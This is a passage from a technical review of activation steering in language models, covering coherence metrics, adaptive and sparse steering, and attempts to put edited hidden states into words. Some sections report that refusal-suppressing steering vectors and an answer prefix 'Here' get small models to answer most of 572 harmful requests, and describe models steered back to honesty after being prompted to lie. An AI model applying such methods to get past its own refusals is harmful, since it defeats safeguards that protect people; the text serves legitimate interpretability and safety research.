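### Why perplexity misleads

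Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text of T tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁))

Lower perplexity means that the text was easier to predict, and many steering studies treat this as a sign of fluency. But repetitive text is also easy to predict. One steered model in Macocco and colleagues' experiments wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over. Suppose the first 10 tokens of such a text have a probability of 0.1 each, and the next 90, which only repeat them, have a probability of 0.98 each. The perplexity is then about 1.3. An ordinary passage whose tokens each have a probability of 0.2 has a perplexity of 5, so it would be rated much less fluent than the repetitive text.

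Fluent text can also score badly on perplexity if it is hard to predict, as when a fine-tuned model described a sound as "like the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer". Across 48 combinations of model and method, Macocco and colleagues found a rank correlation of zero between perplexity and a judge model's fluency scores.

The type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total, had a correlation of 0.81 with the same scores. The carrot sentence has 6 different words out of 10, a ratio of 0.6, and ten copies of it have a ratio of 0.06. The ratio works here because repetition was the main failure in these experiments, but a list of random words with no repeats would also get a perfect score.

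Judge models can detect both kinds of failure, but they also make errors. The judge in this study gave the same fluency score as the human raters, who were the paper's authors, in 1,004 of 1,188 cases. The judge and the raters agreed less often on whether a text followed its instructions. A judge that scores only the target concept can also give a high score to a text that just repeats "carrot". Scoring the concept and fluency separately helps to avoid this.

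The meaning of a perplexity figure also depends on which text was scored. Aparin and Gaintseva measured how well the steered model predicts passages written by people, so repetitive output can't lower their figure, but the figure doesn't directly show what the steered model would write. Izawa and colleagues scored their steered text with the unsteered model, and Eshraghi and colleagues scored theirs with GPT-2. Those figures can improve when the steered text becomes repetitive.

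### Adapting the strength to each state

The first family of remedies changes the size of the push according to the current hidden state. Vogels and colleagues collect states from prompts on which the model already shows the wanted behaviour, and reduce them to a few dimensions with principal component analysis, written PCA below. They then use the largest strength that keeps the steered state within a set distance ε of this group:

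α = max α, subject to d(PCA(h + αv)) ≤ ε

The distance d is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation as larger in directions where the group varies little:

d(x)² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here μ is the group's mean and Σ is its covariance matrix. The limit ε is the distance within which 95 per cent of the group falls. Suppose, in one dimension, that μ is 4, the standard deviation is 1, ε is 2, and the vector has length 1. A state at 1 gets a push of 5 and a state at 5 gets a push of 1, so both end up at 6, the edge of the permitted range. In more dimensions, the constraint becomes a quadratic equation in α, which the program can solve at every token. If no strength brings the state within range, the method uses the strength that brings it closest.

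Vogels and colleagues score steering by the share of unaligned answers it corrects, with negative scores when it spoils more answers than it corrects. Across six models and two behaviours, hallucination and a preference for immediate rewards, their adaptive method averaged 0.39, compared with 0.05 for a fixed strength of 1. Perplexity was 4.2 with the adaptive method and 3.9 with the fixed strength, so the greater effect came with a small loss of coherence by this measure.

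But the adaptive method also pushed harder. On Gemma 2 2B its average strength on these two behaviours was 0.21 and 0.33, compared with 0.08 for the fixed method, and the paper doesn't test a fixed push of equal size. The range check is also incomplete. PCA keeps only 40 per cent of the variance, so a state could move far out of range in the remaining dimensions without violating the limit.

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, leave many tokens alone. They train a classifier to separate honest from dishonest responses, or compassionate from dismissive ones, and measure each state's projection ρ onto the resulting direction v̂. If ρ is above the classifier's boundary m, they don't steer. Below it, one method moves the state to a fixed target s, and the other reflects it across the boundary:

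target: h′ = h + (s − ρ)v̂

mirror: h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v̂

With m = 0 and α = 1, the mirror method moves a state at −3 to 3, but it moves a state at −0.1 only to 0.1. The target method moves both states to the same value.

Herbster and colleagues used these methods to restore honesty and compassion in Llama 3.3 70B after a system prompt had told it to be dishonest or dismissive. On single responses, uniform steering preserved coherence about as well as the selective methods, partly because they chose settings that kept at least 90 per cent of normal coherence. Over ten-turn conversations about emotional problems, however, coherence declined under uniform steering but held up under both selective methods. Uniform steering also produced the most repetition and the largest losses on general benchmarks.

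The gentler mirror method preserved these abilities best but had less effect. On a standard honesty test, the target method raised the score from 53.6 to 81.2 per cent, and the mirror method raised it to 75.5. In a game where two impostors must lie to the other players, steering the impostors towards honesty raised the other players' win rate from 49 per cent to 95 with the target method and 80 with the mirror method. Selective steering also depends on where the boundary lies. In Llama, many neutral tokens fell near or below the honesty boundary, so the target method moved them too and lowered benchmark scores.

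### Restoring length and clamping the projection

Eshraghi and colleagues combine their sparse steering with corrections to the steered state h̃. One restores the length of the original state h, and another keeps the projection onto the steering vector within fixed limits:

length: h̃ ← h̃ ‖h‖ / ‖h̃‖

clamping: h̃ ← h̃ + (ŝ − s)v, where s = h̃ · v and ŝ is s limited to the range 0 to 40

For example, if the projection is 55, clamping subtracts 15v. The method also penalises reused tokens. With all three measures, perplexity fell from about 82 to 30 and repetition fell by about two thirds.

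These results don't show which measure helped. The penalty on reused tokens reduces repetition directly, and Aparin and Gaintseva found that restoring the length after a fixed push made little difference by itself. Clamping removes part of any push that exceeds the limit, so it could weaken the steering. Eshraghi and colleagues say the measures don't weaken it because the push is the same in both conditions, but they would need to compare trait scores with and without the measures to confirm this.

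### Choosing the vector and the tokens

Izawa and colleagues looked for a better place to steer. The residual stream carries information about much besides the persona, and they suspect that a vector taken from it amplifies this unrelated material. They therefore scored each attention head by how much it contributes to the persona direction in the attention output:

score = ⟨f(oᵢ)Wᵢ, f(attention output)⟩

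Here oᵢ is the output of head i, Wᵢ is the matrix that carries it into the residual stream, and f is the difference between the averages with and without the persona. Three heads in one layer stood out in each model. Switching off high-scoring heads in Qwen sharply reduced the persona without harming coherence.

Izawa and colleagues then steered only those three heads. They rated each method by the highest trait score it could reach while keeping coherence above a threshold, averaged over thresholds from 80 upwards. For amplifying humour in Qwen, steering the three heads scored 60.7, and steering the residual stream just after attention scored 29.6. Head steering came first in 11 of 12 comparisons in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama. It did worse at amplifying hallucination in Llama, where it scored 38.5 against 56.3 for the residual stream. When used to amplify harmful traits, head steering sometimes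 also did more damage to MMLU scores and instruction-following.

A little algebra changes the interpretation of this result. Adding αf(oᵢ) to each selected head adds the following vector to the residual stream:

α Σ f(oᵢ)Wᵢ

Because this is a fixed vector, head steering amounts to steering the residual stream just after attention with a different vector. The improvement therefore shows that the usual vector contained something harmful or unnecessary that the vector from the three heads lacks, not that the residual stream is the wrong place to intervene.

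Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, accounts for fluency when building the vector. The method adds sparse-autoencoder features one at a time to bring the model's pattern of active features closer to that of a target dataset. It rejects any feature that would move the pattern too far from that of a reference dataset. Morise steered Llama 3.1 8B towards seven kinds of discussion question, such as questions about causes or alternatives. For five of the seven, the model wrote more of the intended questions before fluency declined, but fluency fell for all of them at high strengths. Each output was a single question, so the experiment doesn't test whether a longer text would stay coherent.

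Sparse steering keeps the vector and reduces the number of pushes:

h̃ₜ = hₜ + mₜαv, where mₜ is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise

Steering fewer tokens weakens the effect more on some tasks than on others. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering half the tokens kept over 95 per cent of the reduction in toxicity. In Gemma 2 2B, when p was cut from 0.9 to 0.5, the reduction in toxicity shrank only from 0.263 to 0.237, but the gain in fearful language fell from 0.251 to 0.108. The best steering strength rose as p fell, and these larger individual pushes recover some of the lost effect.

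Eshraghi and colleagues don't compare this with the simplest alternative, a push of strength pα at every token, which has the same average size. Toxicity barely changes between p = 0.5 and p = 0.9, so a weaker push at every token might also have preserved most of the effect. Text can still be incoherent with fewer pushes. In one example with p = 0.5, the model wrote "I'm scared of dying so please don't die" in a confused account of an illness. A classifier gave the passage a 0.98 probability of expressing fear.

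### Crude steering or steering in general

Adding a fixed vector v to a hidden state h must destroy coherence once its coefficient α is large enough. As α grows, the direction of h + αv approaches the direction of v whatever h was, so the steered state loses the information that distinguished one context from another. These remedies change how much effect a person can get before reaching this limit, but none of them removes it.

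The same trade-off appears when researchers change the weights. Xu and colleagues compared steering vectors with direct weight changes and with LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to the weights. They took pairs of answers to the same question, A₊ with the target concept and A₋ with its opposite, and measured

preference = log [P(A₊) / P(A₋)]

utility = log [(P(A₊) + P(A₋)) / (1 − P(A₊) − P(A₋))]

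Scaling up any of the three interventions raised preference until it levelled off, while utility fell. However, utility as defined here also falls if the model switches to a third answer that is just as good. The fine-tuned models that Macocco and colleagues tested, which used LoRA at its trained strength, wrote fluently about the target concept. Scaling an intervention far beyond the strength that suits it may therefore be the common cause of the loss of coherence.

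In principle, changing hidden states doesn't have to damage text. Suppose a model writes a coherent story about carrots because it was prompted to. If someone copies its last-layer state at every step into a run without that instruction, the second run will have the same probabilities for every next token and can produce the same story. This edit is useless in practice because it needs the prompted run, but it shows that the loss of coherence comes from simplifying the edit, usually to one direction averaged over many texts and added everywhere.

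An experiment could test which simplification in standard steering makes text less coherent. It would run the model on the same text with and without a prompt for the trait, and record the difference between the middle-layer states at every token. It would then steer separately with these exact differences, with their average over each response, and with their average over all responses, which is close to the standard vector. Human readers would compare long texts from each method at equal trait scores, with ordinary prompted text as the benchmark. If the exact differences preserved coherence and the averages did not, better vectors and token-by-token control could remove much of the trade-off between trait expression and coherence at useful strengths. If the exact differences also produced worse text than prompting, editing a single middle layer would be part of the problem.

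## Whether an edited state can be put back into words

If an edit shows how a model decides, we should be able to say in words what the edit changed. A description is faithful if adding it to the unedited model's prompt shifts the answers to new questions in the same way the edit does. Most methods for turning edited vectors into words have never been tested this way, and the simplest, listing the tokens nearest to each vector, would clearly fail.

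### Nearest words

In 2021, Khashabi and colleagues showed how little the nearest words need to reveal about a soft prompt. They trained soft prompts for GPT-2 on five classification tasks, with the model's weights fixed. Ordinary training adjusts the prompt's vectors p to reduce a loss ℓ(p), which measures errors on the task. They added a term that pulls p towards e, the embeddings of a text chosen in advance:

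loss = ℓ(p) + γ‖p − e‖² / L

L is the number of tokens in the text, and γ, usually 0.01, sets the strength of the pull. Training started at e, so the vectors only had to move far enough to solve the task.

None of the 62 chosen texts described the task. Thirty-two were instructions for other tasks, and 30 were random sentences from a large text collection. The table compares soft prompts trained with the pull toward these texts to soft prompts of the same length trained without it. The last column shows how closely each prompt's nearest words matched the chosen text.

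| Task | Accuracy without the pull (%) | Accuracy with the pull (%) | Word overlap with the chosen text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes | 92.4 | 91.9 | 98.1 |
| Film reviews, five classes | 50.3 | 49.3 | 94.2 |
| News topics | 88.1 | 87.3 | 97.4 |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5 | 89.2 | 95.9 |
| Type of question | 88.0 | 86.0 | 86.1 |

On four of the tasks, the prompts stayed within 2 per cent of the best accuracy, and on the fifth they lost 2.3 per cent. One prompt sorted news stories with 89 per cent accuracy, although its nearest words were an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another graded film reviews, and its nearest words were a line of computer code. Pulling the vectors towards a correct description of the task gave no advantage over pulling them towards other text, with an average loss of about 1.5 per cent in both cases.

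When the projection missed a word, the substitute sometimes hinted at the task. In two of the film-review prompts, "terrible" replaced a word or a comma, and in a news prompt "Category" replaced "and". A reader who didn't already know the task would probably think these were glitches.

The problem was worse in larger models. On two-class film reviews, the pull reduced the smallest GPT-2's accuracy by 1.2 per cent and the largest's by only 0.2 per cent. Khashabi and colleagues explain that infinitely many vectors project to the same token, and that a deeper network can turn small differences among them into large differences in output. This is plausible, but the largest model also has wider embeddings (1,600 entries against 768), so training has more numbers to adjust.

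Khashabi and colleagues built these prompts to mislead, so the results show that nearest words can be wrong, not how often they are. Saglam and Kalogerias had no such aim when they edited prompt embeddings to make continuations less toxic. The direction of increasing toxicity that they estimate from noisy trials is

g = (1/N) Σ [Φ(X + μU) − Φ(X)] U / μ

Here Φ(X) is the toxicity score of the text that follows embeddings X, and U is one of N random noise matrices, scaled by μ.

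GPT-2 Large wrote at least one toxic continuation in three tries for 63.9 per cent of 1,199 provocative prompts before the edit and 0.3 per cent after it. The second figure makes the method look better than it is, because the method stops as soon as the classifier used to measure toxicity no longer rates the text as toxic. But a different classifier also found less toxicity after the edit.

Every edited prompt still projected to its original tokens, partly because the method limits the angle between the edited and original embeddings. But if the nearest tokens stay the same after an edit that changes the output, they can't describe the edit.

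### The proof that no prompt matches a steered state

The theorem mentioned earlier from *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, by Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, shows that, with probability one, no text would put the model in the steered state, even text further from the original prompt.

The proof starts from the fact that prompts are countable. Each prompt is a finite sequence of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so one could list them all.

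Next, the proof compares a steered prompt s with a candidate prompt s′. Let a be the state that the model computes for s just before the addition of the steering vector v, and let b be the ordinary state for s′. The quantity

g = ‖b − (a + v)‖²

is zero only if the two states match exactly. In models with smooth activation functions, every hidden state is a real-analytic function of the weights, which means that a power series gives its exact value near any setting of the weights. Sums and squares of analytic functions are analytic too, so g is analytic in the weights and v together.

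An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. A single case in which g is not zero rules out the first possibility. Mishra and colleagues get this case from an earlier theorem that two different prompts almost never produce the same state, so g is not zero when v is zero. If the initial weights and v come from a continuous distribution such as a Gaussian, the probability of an exact match is therefore zero for each pair of prompts. Since there are only countably many pairs, the probability that any of them match is also zero. The earlier theorem also shows that different prompts still almost never produce the same state after ordinary training.

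A real steering vector is a difference of means, so it depends on the same weights as the states and is not random. But that difference is an average of analytic functions, so g is still analytic, and the argument works as long as there is one example without a match. Mishra and colleagues construct such examples by hand, including a network whose layers do nothing and whose position vectors point in different directions. They also show that a vector chosen to force a match at one position fails to match at the next, again with probability one.

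A state can fail to match any prompt's state exactly and still be very close to one. Suppose three prompts produce states at 1, 2 and 4 on a line. A push from 1 reaches another prompt's state only if its size is exactly 1 or 3. A push of 1.001 misses by 0.001, but under the theorem this is a mismatch just as a miss of 1,000 would be. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a prompt could produce a state close enough to have the same effect, and Mishra and colleagues leave approximate closeness to future work. The theorem also doesn't cover the rounding in real models, although they saw the same pattern when they tested a model with 4-bit weights.

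### Looking for a prompt anyway

Mishra and colleagues also searched for matching prompts in three chat models with 0.5 to 1 billion weights. They used one vector that suppresses refusals and another that produces an "evil" persona, with ten test prompts for each.

Their first search, an algorithm called SipIt, tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position until one reproduces the given state, then keeps that token and moves to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from ordinary states but failed at the first token every time with steered states. When they kept the nearest token at each position anyway, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the model gave its unsteered answer. Reading the nearest tokens thus fails for hidden states in much the same way as for input embeddings.

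SipIt considers only prompts of the same length as the original. To search more widely, the researchers put up to 64 harmful requests, each with a steered answer, before the test question. With 32 or 64 examples, the Llama model often stopped refusing, but its hidden states were further from the steered ones than with no examples. The researchers conclude that the examples and the steering vector work by different mechanisms. But a long prefix changes hidden states in many ways that are unrelated to refusal, and a plain distance measure includes all of them. In the other two models, the distance hardly rose.

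In a further test, the Llama model copied a steered answer word for word when the prompt contained that answer and an instruction to repeat it, but its hidden states still didn't match the steered ones. The same text can therefore come from different states, so a prompt may produce the same behaviour as steering even if no prompt produces the same state.

Mishra and colleagues' own comparison suggests that such prompts may be easy to find for some edits. They made models begin their answers with the word "Here" and counted how many of 572 harmful requests the models didn't refuse. The table gives percentages for five of the seven models.

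| Model | No intervention | Answer begins with "Here" | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 55.9 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 47.7 | 77.4 | 100.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.1 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.8 | 92.8 | 99.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, hardened against edits to its hidden states | 0.0 | 0.0 | 91.0 |

In most of these models, one word affected refusals almost as much as the vector did. The scoring probably overstates the similarity, because it only searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which are less likely in an answer that starts with "Here". Some of these answers also included strong warnings. In the hardened model, the word had no effect, while steering still worked. This supports Mishra and colleagues' practical conclusion that breaking a model's safeguards by steering is not evidence that users could break them with a prompt.

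### Writing text from an edited embedding

Another approach is to generate a text from the edited vector itself. Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024), in *Intervention Lens*, did this for short biographies. An encoder turns a biography s into a single vector, an edit f changes the gender information in that vector, and a trained inverter turns the result back into text:

s′ = enc⁻¹(f(enc(s)))

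The inverter makes a first guess. It then encodes the guess, compares the result with the target vector and revises the guess, repeating these steps up to a set number of times. The main edit changes the vectors of one gender so that their mean and covariance match those of the other.

The edits usually changed the subject's apparent gender, as intended. Human annotators identified 82 per cent of women's biographies as men's after the edit, up from 3 per cent before it, and 86 per cent of men's biographies as women's, up from 10 per cent. The rewritten texts also exposed associations that the encoder had learned. "Ms" often replaced "Dr." when the edit made a doctor female, and words such as "developer" became more common when it made the subject male.

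It is hard to tell which changes come from the edit and which from the inverter. One lawyer's biography mentions an award for 2017–2018. The female version gives the year as 2016 and adds family law to the lawyer's practice areas. The year is unrelated to gender, so the inverter probably caused that change, but either could have added family law. Avitan and colleagues therefore compared word counts in the edited biographies with those in biographies that they had encoded and inverted without an edit. Inversion alone loses information. A classifier trained on these unedited reconstructions identified professions with 81.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 86.4 per cent for one trained on the originals.

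This encoder is also an easier case than a model that writes text. Its vector is meant to summarise a whole passage, so there is a passage to recover. A hidden state in the middle of a language model belongs to one position and helps predict what comes next, so it may not correspond to any single text.

### Rerunning the same sentence

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, ask instead how a particular sentence would have turned out if the model had been edited before writing it. Simply sampling again from the edited model wouldn't answer this, because chance alone would change the words. They separate the chance from the computation by writing each sampled token as

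token = the i that maximises sᵢ + uᵢ

Here sᵢ is the score of token i and uᵢ is random noise from the Gumbel distribution. Sampling this way gives exactly the softmax probabilities. For an observed sentence, their algorithm draws noise values that would have led the original model to choose those words. It then runs the edited model with the same noise.

In the earlier two-token example, an edit changes the scores of A and B from (2, 1) to (1, 2). If the noise is (0.1, 0.5), the totals change from (2.1, 1.5) to (1.1, 2.5), so the output changes from A to B. If the noise is (1.5, −0.2), the totals change from (3.5, 0.8) to (2.5, 1.8), so the output stays A. The method thus shows which of the original words the edit would have changed.

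Ravfogel and colleagues first applied the method to 500 continuations of Wikipedia openings, which the edits should not have changed. The most precise edits, which changed one fact in the model's weights, still altered 10 to 15 per cent of the text. Steering towards honesty or a different gender altered more of it.

They then looked at 75 sentences in which GPT-2-XL had placed the Louvre in Paris. The edit was again a change to the weights, intended to move the museum to Rome, so this test is only indirect evidence about steering. Of the rewritten sentences, 54.6 per cent placed the Louvre in Rome and 45.4 per cent still mentioned Paris. Other details changed too. In one sentence, the museum's founder changed from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian, and its founding date from 1308 to 1108.

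Some of these changes are indirect effects of the edit. Once "Rome" replaces "Paris", the model continues from a different context, in which a pope is a more likely founder. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that small differences accumulate in this way. One could measure this effect by replacing "Paris" with "Rome" by hand and letting the unedited model finish the sentence with the same noise. The rewritten sentence also depends on how one models the randomness in sampling, because other kinds of noise can give the same probabilities but different sentences. The method is good for finding side effects, but each rewritten sentence is one example of what the edit does, so a reader still has to work out the general rule.

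### Models trained to describe hidden states

Much of the work since 2024 has trained language models to describe hidden states directly. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen and colleagues built on earlier decoders that answered questions about narrow topics, such as a model's beliefs about its user. They trained their own decoders on a wider range of questions and tested them on tasks very different from those used in training.

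A hidden state may contain a concept that an oracle doesn't mention. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what a hidden state contains from what the oracle can put into words, and describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. A researcher who asks such an oracle about an edit could get a fluent answer that leaves out the main change.

Natural language autoencoders write a description of a hidden state and then rebuild the state from it, which provides a built-in check on the description. But *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) points out that false claims about the input in these descriptions do not become rarer with training, even though training rewards accurate reconstruction. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* notes that training scores each description against one target state and never against alternatives, so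 nothing pushes the description to rule out other states.

A description of an edited hidden state could leave out the edit completely and still score as well as usual. Suppose a state has length 10, measured from the average state, and a steering vector of length 3 is added at right angles to it. The squared length rises from 100 to 109, so the steering vector accounts for about 8 per cent of it. The autoencoders described earlier recover 60 to 80 per cent of the variance, so that 8 per cent could fall within what they usually miss. A better check would convert the description back into a vector and test whether it is closer to the edited state than to the original one.

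The experiment that changed a rabbit to a mouse in a description of Claude's hidden state avoids this problem because it starts with words and turns the difference between the two descriptions into a vector. But someone with an unexplained steering vector needs to turn the vector into words.

### Rebuilding the question from a latent thought

Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Test-Time Reconstruction Close the Loop on Latent Reasoning?*, check hidden reasoning by trying to recover the question from it. Their method, ReLAT, first has the model produce 16 latent vectors in place of written reasoning. Each is an average of all token embeddings, weighted by the model's next-token probabilities. The same model then tries to reproduce the question Q, with tokens q₁ to q_m, from these vectors E. The loss is

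L = −Σ log P(qₖ | E, q₁ … qₖ₋₁)

ReLAT reduces this loss by training a small addition to the model's weights for 16 steps, which it discards after each question. It is therefore brief retraining rather than steering as defined here.

Qwen3-8B solved 22 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems with ReLAT, 15 without it, and 17 with a method that passes on latent states unchecked. The 22 came from the best of four learning rates, and the other three gave 16 to 19. ReLAT also took 1,168 seconds per problem, while the ordinary model took 434. A control that trained the model to reproduce the question without the latent vectors did worse than ReLAT on all three benchmarks where Yuan and colleagues tried it. On AIME 2025, for example, the control scored 50.0 per cent and ReLAT scored 63.3. Routing the reconstruction through the latent vectors therefore seems to help.

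The higher scores can't show that the latent vectors contained useful reasoning, because in the algorithm as printed, the model writes its final answer from the original question with the adapted weights, and the vectors are no longer in its input. Passing the check doesn't show this either, since a perfect copy of the question would pass without containing any reasoning. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that reconstruction is not sufficient for a correct answer.

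They do consider recovering the question necessary, but that is doubtful too. A model that has added 9, 5 and 2 balloons needs only the total and could discard who owned them. Recovering the question tests whether a latent state still contains the problem, which is different from putting the state's content into words.

### Asking the edited model

An edited model might be able to report the change itself. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tests this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) with a technique called concept injection. In one case, he recorded a model's hidden states on a text in capital letters, subtracted those on a control text, and added the difference to the model's hidden states while it answered a question. The prompt explained that someone might inject "thoughts" into the model's activations and asked whether it noticed any. Nothing was injected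 on control trials. On some of the other trials, the model reported an injection and named the concept.

In Lindsey's examples, the model reports the injection immediately, before its own text shows any sign of it. The model therefore can't be inferring the injection from related words it has already written, so the detection must depend on its hidden states. Lindsey cautions that the rest of such an answer may still be confabulated. Even the two best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, flagged only about 20 per cent of injections, according to *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’*, a Transformer news article on the research.

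Naming the injected concept is weaker evidence of introspection than it seems. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) points out that adding a "bread" direction in a late layer makes a model more likely to write "bread". In the two-token example, adding (−1, 1) makes the model output B, and nobody would call that introspection. The paper therefore scores detection and naming separately, and credits a model with awareness only if it reports an injection more often when there has been one than when there hasn't. That comparison isn't enough by itself, because an injection could make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. One way to test for this is to apply the same injection and ask unrelated questions whose correct answer is "no".

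A model can also carry information about an injection without reporting it. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) describes injecting concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model denied any injection by default, but applying the output head to earlier layers revealed clear signs of detection, which faded in the last few layers. Adding a document that argued for the possibility of AI introspection to the prompt raised the detection rate from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

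The model identified the injected concept well above chance but far from reliably. There were nine concepts, and if each is equally likely, identifying one requires log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured 0.61 bits of mutual information between injected and recovered concepts without the document, and 1.05 bits, about a third of the maximum, with it.

The researchers in these experiments also built their vectors from concepts that already have short names. A model's report on the "yes" vector of Cox and colleagues would be harder to check, because nobody knows whether that vector stands for "yes", for plausibility or for something without a common name.

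### Scoring a translation

Testing a translation by its effects gets round the missing answer key. The researcher takes questions that played no part in finding the text and runs each one three times: without any change, with the edit, and with the text added to the prompt of the unedited model. One possible score is

fidelity = 1 − d(edited, prompted) / d(edited, unedited)

where d is the average difference between the answer probabilities in two conditions. Suppose the probability of answer B is 0.27 without any change, 0.73 with the edit and 0.65 with the text. The fidelity is then 1 − 0.08/0.46, or about 0.83. A text without any effect scores 0, and one that moves the answers the wrong way scores below 0.

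Any test of whether a text reproduces an edit must use new questions, because an instruction to copy the steered answer would reproduce that answer perfectly but be useless for the next question. Some questions should also fall outside the edit's intended subject. Ravfogel and colleagues found that edits have side effects, and a text that leaves these out is at best a partial translation of the edit.

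The test could distinguish between possible translations of the "yes" vector. One candidate is an instruction to treat the sentences as plausible, and another is an instruction to answer "yes" to everything. Both push the model towards "yes" when the question is whether a sentence about sport is plausible. When the question is whether the sentence is implausible, the first instruction pushes towards "no" and the second still pushes towards "yes". Applying the edit to this reversed question would show which instruction is the better translation.

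The highest-scoring text would describe the edit's effect rather than the vector itself, since many vectors may have the same effect. If no text scored well, the search might have missed a good one. But if extensive searches kept failing for an edit with a strong and consistent effect, that would be evidence that steering can change a model in a way that no practical prompt can.
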